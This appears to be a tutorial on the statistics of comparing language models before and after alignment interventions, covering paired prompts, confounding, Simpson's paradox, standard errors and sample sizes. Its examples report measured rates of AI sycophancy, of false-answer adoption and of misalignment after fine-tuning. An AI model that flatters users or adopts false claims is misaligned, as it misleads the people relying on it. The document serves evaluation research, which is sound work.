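# Comparing language models on the same prompts to measure the effects of alignment interventions

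## What is being compared when two models answer the same prompts?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and generates a response. Developers alter these models to make them, for example, more honest or less willing to help with a crime. This work is called alignment. The usual way to test an alteration is to give the same prompts to the model with and without it, and count how often each version shows the behaviour the developers wanted to change.

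The change made to a model is called the *intervention*. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples), direct edits to a model's stored knowledge, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of responses guide the training. A system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text) is also an intervention, as is an oversight method, such as having a second model check the first one's work. Each side of the comparison, here the old model and the new one, is called an *arm*.

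Researchers measure the *behaviour rate*, the share of responses that show the behaviour. For example, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by having a simulated user press an assistant for agreement over a ten-turn conversation. With an ordinary system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed on 27.4% of 390 scenarios. With a system prompt that put accuracy first, it failed on 3.1%. The intervention is the change of system prompt, and its measured effect is a fall of about 24 percentage points in the failure rate.

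A *judge*, often another language model, decides which responses count toward the rate, and the rate depends a good deal on the judge's cut-off. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misalignment rates before and after fine-tuning, using various cut-off scores from 50 to 90 for a "misaligned" response. The rates changed with the cut-off, but the before-and-after pattern held for all four models and all three tasks, so in that case the comparison was less sensitive to the cut-off than the individual rates were.

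### Prompts have rates of their own

Some prompts elicit a behaviour far more often than others, whichever model answers. A prompt's own tendency to elicit the behaviour is called the *prompt effect*. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, eight models had an average sycophancy rate of 57% in scenarios about family and friends and 30% in scenarios about science and technology. If an evaluator gave one model mostly family scenarios and the other mostly science ones, the difference between their sycophancy rates would partly reflect the scenarios. Statisticians call this bias confounding.

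The same prompt can produce different responses because a model normally builds its response by choosing each next piece of text at random from a weighted list of candidates. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) therefore treats a model's output as a random variable. Its distribution depends on the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, which govern the random choice. Each prompt thus has some probability of producing a response that shows the behaviour being studied. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the prompt's elicitation probability and reports that for many prompts it is below 1% but not zero. Even a request that the model nearly always refuses can get a useful answer if someone asks often enough.

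A single response to a prompt shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. To estimate the probability of the behaviour, an evaluator needs *repeat samples*, which are several responses from the same model to the same prompt. If 14 of 200 responses show the behaviour, the estimate is 7%.

How much of the variation lies between prompts, and how much is chance on a given prompt? Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times on each of three models. Depending on the model, only 49 to 62% of the scenarios got the same verdict all three times. Had every scenario had a fixed outcome, the figure would have been 100%. Had all scenarios shared one probability of failure, equal to the model's overall rate, it would have been between a quarter and a third. So the scenarios do differ, and chance still has a large say within each of them. (Some of that chance comes from the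 simulated user, which words its messages afresh in every run and reacts to what the assistant wrote.)

### The target

Write p(x) for the probability that a response to prompt x shows the behaviour without the intervention, and q(x) for the same probability with it. On that one prompt the intervention's effect is q(x) − p(x). The target of the whole exercise is the average of this difference over a stated population of prompts:

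effect = average of [q(x) − p(x)] over all prompts x in the population

An effect of −0.06 means that six fewer responses in every hundred show the behaviour with the intervention than without it. The intervention may well add the behaviour on some prompts while removing it on others.

The population of prompts is part of the definition of an effect, because the same intervention can have opposite effects on different populations. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models a question together with a passage that supported a false answer, and counted how often the model adopted that answer. In one arm, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, where the two conflicted, to give the answer it believed correct. In the other arm, which used instructions they call Verify, they told it to check the passage and then either answer from it or abstain. For Meta's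 Llama 4 Maverick, Verify raised the adoption of false answers by 6.0 points on questions about events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, but lowered it by 12.0 points on questions about later events.

The 6.0-point rise is an average over all the earlier questions. Adoption rose by 12.3 points on the 959 that the model could answer correctly without a passage, and fell by 0.9 points on the other 866. The measured effect of Verify on Llama 4 Maverick therefore depends on which questions are included, and an even mixture of earlier and later events would put it at about −3 points.

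### Two treatments for the same prompt

Doctors would like to know q(x) − p(x) for each patient but cannot observe it. *Problem of causal inference*, a section of a statistics textbook, gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years on the standard treatment but only one year after a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, nobody can observe how long she would have lived after the surgery. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and usually cite Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*, for it. Doctors can sometimes give a patient both treatments in turn, but the first may have lasting effects, and the illness may have changed by the time the second begins.

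Language models mostly avoid this difficulty. Answering a prompt does not change the model's stored parameters, and a new conversation contains nothing from the previous one. An evaluator can therefore give both models the same prompt, in either order or at the same time, without either response affecting the other. Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, and the evaluator has to switch that feature off. Pope and colleagues gave the original and altered models the same prompts because, when the context is the same, differences in the output reflect the models.

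Joyce's doctors see only one of two outcomes, whereas the evaluator sees both. But the evaluator still doesn't observe p(x) or q(x) directly. Without repeat samples, each outcome is a single draw from a random process.

### Five hundred prompts

A made-up example will serve from here on. An evaluator has 500 prompts and takes one response per arm to each. The judge marks every response for the behaviour, and the prompts sort into four groups:

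| | New model shows it | New model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model shows it** | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| **Old model does not** | 15 | 380 | 395 |
| **Total** | 75 | 425 | 500 |

The old model's behaviour rate is 105 out of 500, or 21%. The new model's is 75 out of 500, or 15%. The intervention seems to have lowered the rate by six percentage points.

The same six-point drop can be calculated prompt by prompt. Each response scores 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and the *paired difference* is the new model's score minus the old model's on the same prompt. It is −1 on 45 prompts, +1 on 15 and 0 on the other 440, so the average is (15 − 45)/500, or −0.06. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses the within-item change as its main measure, on the grounds that pairing removes each model's baseline on each item.

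The 60 prompts on which the arms' outcomes differ are the *discordant prompts*. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) also uses the term for test questions on which differently aligned models produce different outcomes. Only these prompts contribute to the difference between the arms. One response per arm is not enough to conclude that the intervention improved the outcome on each of the 45 prompts and worsened it on each of the 15, because outcomes can also differ by chance. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran a sycophancy scenario with the same assistant and system prompt, the judge's verdict changed in 29% of the pairs of runs. Chance alone produces discordant prompts in both directions about equally, so the evidence for an effect is the imbalance of 45 against 15.

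Tables from real studies range from conclusive to inconclusive. Lai and Huang compared their two instructions on OpenAI's o4-mini, using 1,825 questions about earlier events. The model adopted the false answer under both instructions on 612 questions, under neither on 231, only under Verify on 976, and only under the other instruction on 6. The rate of adopting the false answer was therefore 53 percentage points higher under Verify, a difference large enough to be clear without a statistical test.

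*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) treats alignment training as the intervention and compares Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after it. The comparison uses 93 items that both versions answered correctly when the prompt contained no misleading cue. With the cue added, the original model abandoned its answer on 69.9% of the items and the aligned model on 62.4%. Only the original model abandoned its answer on 22 items, and only the aligned model did on 15, so the drop of 7.5 percentage points comes from a net difference of seven items. If the two versions were equally likely to abandon their answers, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.32).

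Many statistics for such tables use *odds* instead of rates. The odds of a behaviour are the number of responses that show it divided by the number that do not. In the 500-prompt example, the odds are 105 to 395, or 0.27, for the old model and 75 to 425, or 0.18, for the new one. Dividing the new odds by the old gives the *overall odds ratio*, 0.66, which compares the models over all 500 prompts. Odds can also be calculated from only the 60 discordant prompts, those on which the models disagreed. The new model showed the behaviour on 15 of these and the old model on the other 45, which gives odds of one to three. This measures something different from the overall odds ratio, because it leaves out the 440 prompts on which the models agreed.

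### What the six points are evidence for

Someone who reports that the rate fell from 21% to 15% could be answering any of three questions, and they need different evidence.

*Do these two models differ on these prompts?* For this question, the 500 prompts are the entire population, and the target is the average of q(x) − p(x) over them. The only randomness comes from sampling the models' responses and from any inconsistency in the judge's judgments. Averaging over repeated samples reduces the effect of both, and a thousand responses per prompt from each model would be enough for practical purposes.

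Researchers usually want to know whether two models differ on a kind of prompt, not just on the 500 prompts in a particular test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe". A different draw would have given a different result. Adding more prompts reduces this uncertainty, but sampling more responses to the same prompts does not.

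In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The margins of error for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. According to NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both findings about such a pair are correct because they concern different populations of questions.

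The kind of prompt a result applies to is only as clear as the procedure that produced the prompts. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidate scenarios for every slot in their test. When a DeepSeek model failed on only one of the two, they kept that one. Because the scenarios were selected to be hard, GPT-6-Astra's rate of 27.4% on them does not estimate how often it flatters people in ordinary use.

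*Did the training method cause the difference?* This question hardly arises separately for a system prompt, which is a fixed text that anyone can add to the same model again. But a training method involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so each *training run* produces a somewhat different model. The new model in the 500-prompt example is just one of those the method could have produced. To account for this variation, the experiments in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* normally use three random seeds, the numbers that fix these choices, and report the mean. With a single run, even perfect answers to the other two questions would apply only to that one model.

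## When do differences between prompts bias a comparison?

In the 500-prompt example, the difference between the two behaviour rates and the average paired difference were both −6 points. The two figures always agree when both arms answer the same complete set of prompts. If there are N prompts, and y₀ and y₁ are the old and new models' scores on a prompt, then

(sum of y₁)/N − (sum of y₀)/N = (sum of [y₁ − y₀])/N

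An evaluator who ignored the pairing and just subtracted one rate from the other would get the same estimate. Pairing changes only the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, writes the usual benchmark comparison in this paired form, as an average of differences on single prompts. (The set has to be complete because, if one arm lacks some responses, the two rates cover different prompts.)

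Giving the models different prompts doesn't necessarily bias the comparison. Suppose the evaluator shuffles 1,000 prompts and gives 500 to each model. One model may get more of the provocative prompts, but both models were equally likely to, so the imbalance is noise and tends to shrink as the number of prompts grows. Bias arises when certain prompts are more likely to go to one model than to the other, and adding more prompts doesn't reduce it.

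Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, split an observed difference into an effect and a bias. Applied to two models, their equation reads:

observed difference = effect + bias

effect = new model's rate on its own prompts − old model's rate on those same prompts

bias = old model's rate on the new model's prompts − old model's rate on its own prompts

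The bias term involves only the old model, so the intervention cannot have produced it. A feature of the prompts, such as their tone, can contribute to the bias only if it affects the behaviour and is distributed differently between the arms. Several such differences can also cancel out, leaving no bias.

### The reversal example

Suppose an intervention makes a model slightly more likely to insult its users. On mild prompts the rate of insults rises from 5% to 8%, and on provocative prompts from 40% to 45%. The old model faces mostly provocative prompts and the new one mostly mild ones:

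| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild prompts** | 10 of 200 (5%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| **Provocative prompts** | 320 of 800 (40%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| **All prompts** | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 154 of 1,000 (15.4%) |

The new model is worse on both kinds of prompt, but its overall rate is less than half the old model's. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the intervention had made the model safer.

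On the new model's prompts, the old model would have had a rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. The effect on those prompts is 15.4 − 12, or +3.4 points. The bias is 12 − 33, or −21 points, and the effect and the bias add up to the observed difference of −17.6 points. Using more prompts in the same proportions would reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

If both models faced an equal mix of mild and provocative prompts, the old model's rate would be 22.5% and the new model's 26.5%, an effect of +4 points. On the old model's prompts, the effect would be +4.6 points. The size of the effect depends on the mix of prompts, but the new model is worse on both kinds, so the effect is positive for any mix.

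Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The usual illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the stylised version in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, one faculty admits 97% of women and 91% of men, and the other admits 33% of women and 20% of men. But the university as a whole admits 78% of women and 84% of men, because a larger share of women than men apply to the faculty that rejects most applicants.

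Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, explains why people find such tables hard to believe. If an action makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup, it must also do so in the whole population, as long as it doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. People tend to read the table as though this condition held. It fails in the insult example, where provocative prompts make up 80% of one arm and 20% of the other. If both arms had the same mix of prompts, no reversal could occur.

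An average over identical prompts can still hide changes in opposite directions. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether alignment aimed at one kind of bias affected others. It found no effect when it ignored context, but analyzing the results by context showed that models had become worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper describes this as Simpson's paradox, but giving both arms the same prompts would not reveal the problem. The remedy is to report results by subgroup.

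Differing mixes can cause a reversal in real data on AI systems. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, studied 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from five AI coding agents. Maintainers accepted 53.8% of the requests that listed a co-author, usually a human, and 79.8% of the rest, which makes human involvement look harmful. But within four of the five agents, requests with a co-author were accepted more often, by 41.2 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 33.5 for Devin. The gaps for the other two of these four were small enough to be chance. OpenAI's Codex had a high acceptance rate, made nearly two thirds of all the requests and hardly ever listed a co-author, so its requests made up most of the group without one.

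### How prompts come to differ between arms

Benchmarks often keep their names while their contents change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance "may evolve over time". If an evaluator scores last year's model on the old version of a test and this year's model on a harder version, the difference between their scores will partly reflect the change in difficulty. The evaluator can avoid this by running the old model again on the new version.

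Differences between prompts can also bias comparisons of published scores from different test sets, and a shared label such as "sycophancy rate" can hide this. GPT-6-Astra's rate of 27.4% came from scenarios that Pulipaka and colleagues selected to be hard. If another laboratory reported 10% for its own model on everyday questions, nobody could tell from the two numbers which model was more sycophantic.

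Comparisons of user traffic before and after a release are harder to repair. Tribbia (2026) points out in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* that a model launch often coincides with a marketing campaign, press coverage and shifts in seasonal demand. New users arrive, and existing users try new things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much real prompts change, using English-language conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. On a similarity scale where lower scores mean a larger shift, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different regions only 0.05. So prompts drift over months, and a launch that brings in users from new countries could change them far more.

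*Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes an experiment during which an online design platform replaced its model. In the control arm, which did not receive the feature being tested, server errors fell from 1.303% to 0.328% of tasks after the replacement. The paper does not attribute this fall to the new model, because traffic and season had also changed. It estimates the feature's effect by comparing users with and without it over the same period.

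OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the effects of a GPT-5 update both in live traffic and on difficult test conversations. The company estimates that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in live traffic as it rolled out the new model and additional safeguards. It had also begun to send sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so the 65% may reflect the new model, the safeguards, the rerouting and any change in what users wrote. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% with the previous GPT-5 to 91% with the new one, so undesired responses fell by about 61%, close to the live figure. For psychosis and mania, undesired responses again fell by 65% in live traffic, but they fell by 89% on the difficult conversations, where the acceptable share rose from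 27% to 92%. The gap could come from the difficulty of the test conversations or from changes in traffic, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two.

Two models that run at the same time can also receive different prompts when a company routes some messages to one of them. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system may switch to a different model when a conversation turns sensitive or emotional, and that it decides message by message. In a comparison of logged responses, the model built to handle distress would receive the most distressing messages. It could have a higher rate of bad responses than the ordinary model even if it were better on every message.

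Users also send different kinds of prompts to different models. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people choose Opus, its most capable class of model, for the kinds of task that are normally better paid. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, 55% of paying users choose Opus for coding and 45% for educational tasks. Developers also give different work to different coding agents. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that maintainers accept 82% of documentation changes but 66% of fixes, so writing a lot of documentation inflates an agent's overall acceptance rate. Devin had a higher acceptance rate than Codex on testing tasks (64.7% against 59.6%) but a lower one overall.

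### Why holding the prompt fixed removes the bias

Causal diagrams show what these cases have in common. An arrow in such a diagram means that one thing influences another. The effect an evaluator wants to measure is the arrow from the model to the behaviour:

model → behaviour

With routing, there is a second connection between the two, because the prompt influences both which model answers and how often the behaviour occurs:

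model ← prompt → behaviour

For traffic before and after a release, the second connection is longer:

model ← date → prompt → behaviour

These second paths create an association between the model and the behaviour, even though the model causes nothing along them. Someone who knows which model answered can guess the date, use the date to guess something about the prompts, and use the prompts to guess something about the behaviour. Pearl calls a path a back-door path if it begins with an arrow into the treatment, which here is the model. To estimate the model's effect, an analyst has to block every back-door path by holding fixed a variable on it.

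The prompt lies on both of the back-door paths above. Once the prompt is fixed, the date provides no further information about it, and the path is blocked. A same-prompt test does this for every prompt in the set. It also removes the arrow into the model altogether, since the evaluator sends each prompt to both arms and nothing about the prompt decides which one answers. The evaluator doesn't need to know which features of the prompt matter. Topic, length, tone and whatever nobody thought to record are all the same in both arms. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, accordingly list paired prompts among the ways to give two versions of a model a shared context for evaluation. (A fixed prompt does not block every path. If the judge's standards changed between the two dates, for example, the verdicts could differ for that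 reason.)

A model can also affect which prompts it receives. Li imagines an experiment in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two models, and each user starts with a routine request for an email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to try something difficult next. In the second round, the old model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the new model gets 10 routine and 80 difficult. The models are equally likely to give a usable response to a routine request, and the new model does so for 70% of difficult requests, against 30% for the old one. The new model's overall success rate in the second round is still lower, at 72.2% against 83.3%, because most of its requests are difficult.

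Random assignment rules out a back-door path here, so the 11-point deficit is a real effect of giving people the new model, at least on this crude measure of success. Li divides such a deficit into a performance effect and a composition effect. On the old model's second-round requests, the new model would succeed 87.8% of the time, so the performance effect is +4.4 points. The composition effect, from the shift toward harder requests, is −15.6 points. A same-prompt test measures only a performance effect, which is the right quantity for someone who wants to know how the model's own behaviour changed. Dong, Cai and Zhao argue more generally in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* that confounding cannot explain every case of the paradox.

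### Adjusting for measured features

When the arms have faced different prompts, an analyst can try to correct for the difference afterwards. The simplest method, standardisation, sorts the prompts into groups, compares the models within each group, and averages the results using one set of weights for both arms:

adjusted difference = sum over groups of [group's weight × (new model's rate in the group − old model's rate in the group)]

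In the insult example, with weights of one half for mild and provocative prompts, this gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5, or +4 points. The correction works because the prompts in the arms differ only in tone, and the analyst has recorded it.

Suppose the logs recorded the length of each prompt but not its tone, and that length had nothing to do with tone. Every length group would then show about 33% for the old model and 15.4% for the new one. After adjustment for length, the new model would still look 17.6 points safer. Greenland and colleagues call what remains after adjustment residual confounding, and the logs would contain no sign of it.

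Yu and colleagues' study shows how much an estimate can change as controls are added. Devin's 33.5-point advantage for requests with a co-author shrank to 1.6 points in comparisons within the same software project. Copilot's advantage fell from 41.2 points to 36.2 within projects, then to 24.4 after a further control for the number of commits (saved sets of changes) in each request. Among requests with several commits, it was 4.8 points, which could easily be chance. But that comparison included only 38 Copilot requests without a co-author, too few to rule out an effect of up to about 22 points.

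This trade-off is common because each added feature divides the data into smaller groups, until few groups contain responses from both arms. Some features should not be held fixed at all. For example, if a human co-author tends to add commits, controlling for the number of commits removes some of the effect of co-authorship. Pearl notes that adding another factor to an analysis can in principle reverse any statistical relationship, so an analyst needs to know what causes what before choosing the controls.

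Reweighting is another way to make the correction. The analyst estimates each prompt's propensity score, the probability that a prompt with its recorded features went to the new model, and weights each response by the inverse of the probability that its prompt went to the model that answered it. In the insult example, 80% of mild prompts went to the new model and 20% to the old one. Each of the new model's 800 mild responses therefore counts as 1.25, and each of the old model's 200 counts as 5, so both models have the equivalent of 1,000 mild responses. The same happens with the provocative prompts, and the weighted rates are 22.5% and 26.5%. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) combines these weights with a model that predicts the outcome from the prompt. The combined estimate approaches the right answer as data accumulate if either the weights or the outcome model is correct, but both depend on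 the recorded features.

Even a log with the full text of every prompt may not be enough to remove bias from a comparison. Almost every prompt is unique, so the analyst has to reduce the text to features such as topic and length, which loses information. How prompts were routed to models may also have depended on something outside the text, such as the user's earlier conversations. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats it as an open research question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough.

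If the prompts are still available and both models still run, replaying the prompts through both is usually better than any of these corrections. Adjustment or reweighting is the only option when the company has withdrawn the old model or, for privacy reasons, kept only totals by category. It is also the only option when the outcome is something a user did, such as returning the next day, and the company released the new model to everyone at once.

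Tribbia proposes a method for that last situation. Updates improve some skills more than others, so among users of the same version, the improvement is largest for those who mostly do the tasks that improved most. The method compares their engagement with other users', using each person's mix of tasks from before the update. On synthetic data with a known effect, it recovered 81 to 88% of that effect, compared with 62% when the mix of tasks came from current use. The method assumes that no unrecorded trait influences both the tasks people choose and how their engagement changes over time, and synthetic data cannot test that assumption for real users.

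All these corrections also need some overlap between the prompts in each arm. If a router sent every message about suicide to one model, the logs would contain no responses from the other model to reweight. To compare the models on those messages, an evaluator would have to give both models the same ones.

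## How much precision does pairing on prompts add?

How much pairing reduces the standard error depends on how closely the two arms' scores rise and fall together from prompt to prompt.

Let A be the new model's score on a randomly drawn prompt and B the old model's, with averages a and b. The paired difference deviates from its own average by

(A − B) − (a − b) = (A − a) − (B − b)

A variance is an average squared deviation. Squaring the right-hand side gives (A − a)² + (B − b)² − 2(A − a)(B − b), and averaging each term gives

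Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive when the models tend to show the behaviour on the same prompts. If each model had its own random set of prompts, the scores would be unrelated and the covariance would be zero.

### The six-point fall

For scores of 0 and 1, the variance is the rate times one minus the rate. In the 500-prompt example that is 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.1659 for the old model and 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 for the new one. The covariance is the share of prompts on which both models show the behaviour, minus the product of the two rates: 60/500 − 0.21 × 0.15 = 0.0885. Dividing by the number of prompts and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference:

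unpaired: √[(0.1659 + 0.1275)/500] = 0.024

paired: √[(0.1659 + 0.1275 − 2 × 0.0885)/500] = 0.015

The six-point fall therefore has a standard error of 2.4 points without pairing and 1.5 with it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points without pairing and from 3.0 to 9.0 with it. An evaluator using separate prompts for each arm would need about 1,260 per arm to match the paired precision.

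For yes-or-no scores, the paired variance can be computed as the share of discordant prompts minus the square of the difference in mean scores, here 0.12 − 0.0036 = 0.1164. The 440 prompts on which the models agreed affect this figure only by counting toward the total number of prompts.

The gain is sometimes smaller. In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after alignment training, the two versions disagreed on 37 of 93 items. Pairing lowers the standard error of that 7.5-point drop only from 6.9 points to 6.5, because the versions' scores were barely correlated (0.12, compared with 0.61 in the 500-prompt example). *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 exam questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but five of the 15 pairs of models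 differed significantly with or without it. Only three of those five differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The covariance can even be negative, for example if an intervention suppresses a behaviour on prompts where it was common and provokes it on prompts where it was rare. The paired standard error is then larger than the unpaired one, but it is still the correct one to use when the models answered the same prompts.

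### What remains after pairing

Pairing removes the variation that prompts cause in both arms alike. The paired differences still vary because the true effect, q(x) − p(x), differs from prompt to prompt, which is prompt noise, and because the responses are random, which is response noise:

Var(A − B) = V_prompt + V_response

V_prompt = variance of q(x) − p(x) across prompts

V_response = average over prompts of p(x)[1 − p(x)] + q(x)[1 − q(x)]

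Even if an intervention did nothing at all, so that p(x) = q(x) everywhere, V_response would remain. If the evaluator takes K responses per arm to each of N prompts and averages them, the response noise shrinks by a factor of K:

(standard error)² = (V_prompt + V_response/K)/N

The formula assumes that prompts are drawn independently. When some prompts are related, such as translations of one question, the standard error usually needs to be larger. The formula also treats the two models as fixed, so increasing N or K doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only one training run.

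A test with one response per arm reveals the sum of the two components, 0.1164 in the example, but not how it divides. Suppose V_prompt is 0.0264 and V_response is 0.09. The standard error would then depend on the design as follows:

| Prompts | Responses per arm to each prompt | Total responses per arm | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
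| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 500 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.7 |

For the same number of responses, new prompts are always at least as good as repeat samples, because they reduce both kinds of noise. Repeat samples make sense when good prompts are scarce, for example when experts have to write each one. If one more prompt costs c times as much as one more response from each arm, the cheapest design takes about √(c × V_response/V_prompt) responses per prompt from each arm, which is about six for c = 10 and the figures above.

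If these particular 500 prompts are the whole population of interest, V_prompt drops out of the formula.

Sometimes repeats add almost no precision. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which tests mathematical ability across languages, uses many versions of each of 100 problem templates. Going from 5 versions per template to 10 removed 6% of the standard error of a model's accuracy, and going from 10 to 20 removed another 3%. Any number of versions beyond 20 could have removed at most another 3.4%. Halving the standard error of 2.3 points would take about 400 templates.

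Those figures are for the accuracy of a single model, where the variance between prompts includes all the variation in difficulty. Pairing cancels any difficulty that affects both models equally, so response noise usually makes up more of the remaining variance, and sampling several responses per prompt helps more.

### Miller's recommendations and sample sizes

Much of the current practice in this area starts from Miller, whose 2024 paper brought standard methods of experimental statistics to language-model evaluation. It makes five recommendations:

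1. Report a standard error with every score.
2. Adjust the standard error when questions come in related groups.
3. Reduce response noise, by averaging repeat samples or by reading the model's probabilities directly.
4. Compare two models through their differences on each question.
5. Calculate before the test whether it has enough questions to detect the effect of interest.

Reading probabilities works when the first token of the response determines the score, as in a multiple-choice test. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 7%, the evaluator can record 0.07 without sampling any responses. When the model reasons before answering, the evaluator has to average over samples instead.

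Miller warns against reducing response noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. Take a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, the variance of its scores is 1/12 from the questions plus 1/6 from the responses. At temperature zero, chances above one half become 1 and the rest become 0. The response noise disappears, but the variance across questions triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged and sampling more responses per question can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. In a test of alignment, a behaviour that a prompt elicits 7% of the time would usually not appear in the results at temperature zero.

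For the fifth recommendation, the evaluator chooses δ, the smallest effect worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_prompt + V_response/K)/δ²

With the variances assumed above, detecting a three-point change takes about 1,000 prompts with one response per arm, or about 390 with five. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest effect that a fixed set of prompts can reliably detect. For the 500 prompts, that effect is 4.3 points with pairing and 6.8 without, so an unpaired test of that size could easily have missed a true fall of six points.

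Miller assumes a prompt variance of 1/9 and no response noise, and calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. The paper mistakenly derives the 1/9 from scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Those assumptions give a paired variance of 1/6 − 2 × 1/24, or 1/12, so the test needs about 727 questions. The advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since most tests have response noise.

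### How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

An evaluator can't tell from the formulas whether prompt noise or response noise will be larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated both from millions of scored answers, comparing every pair of models on each test. In most cases, response noise (which Wang calls prediction noise) was larger than prompt noise (data noise).

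HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, shows what follows from this. For typical pairs of models that solve about half of the problems, Wang gives these approximate figures:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one response | 6% | 12% |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeats | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one response | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged over repeats | 1–2% | 2–4% |

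Either step alone lowers the threshold by a third. Pairing leaves the response noise in place, and averaging leaves the variation in difficulty. Together they remove most of both, and the threshold falls to between a third and a sixth of its original value. (These thresholds are 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time, which is why Miller's planning formula uses 2.8.)

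The advantage is greater for closely related models, as the versions before and after an alignment intervention usually are. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from prompt noise was typically less than half that from response noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, it was about a sixth of that from response noise for two models trained from the same starting point. With one attempt per task, those two models differed by 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive. After averaging each task's results over five successive stages of training, they differed by 3.5 standard errors.

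The variance of single paired differences was also predictable, at close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. Since the unpaired variance for two equally accurate models is 2p(1 − p), pairing typically halves the number of questions needed. An evaluator can use this rule to plan before collecting data. In the 500-prompt example, it would have somewhat overestimated the variance, since a rate of 18% predicts 0.148 and the true figure is 0.116. In the Gemma comparison, it would have greatly underestimated the standard error, predicting 4.9 points against an actual 6.5. Restricting that comparison to items that both versions answered correctly without the misleading cue may have removed much of their shared variation.

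Wang lists several exceptions to these patterns. On multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, the noise is closer to the unpaired level, which is expected if models that guess are equally likely to be right on every question. Two results on SWE-bench Verified were outliers because their developers had filtered one set of answers instead of drawing a new one. Some Llama models gave less varied answers than expected, probably because of faulty settings, and so had more prompt noise. Models trained to imitate larger ones tended to have less sharply peaked distributions than other equally accurate models.

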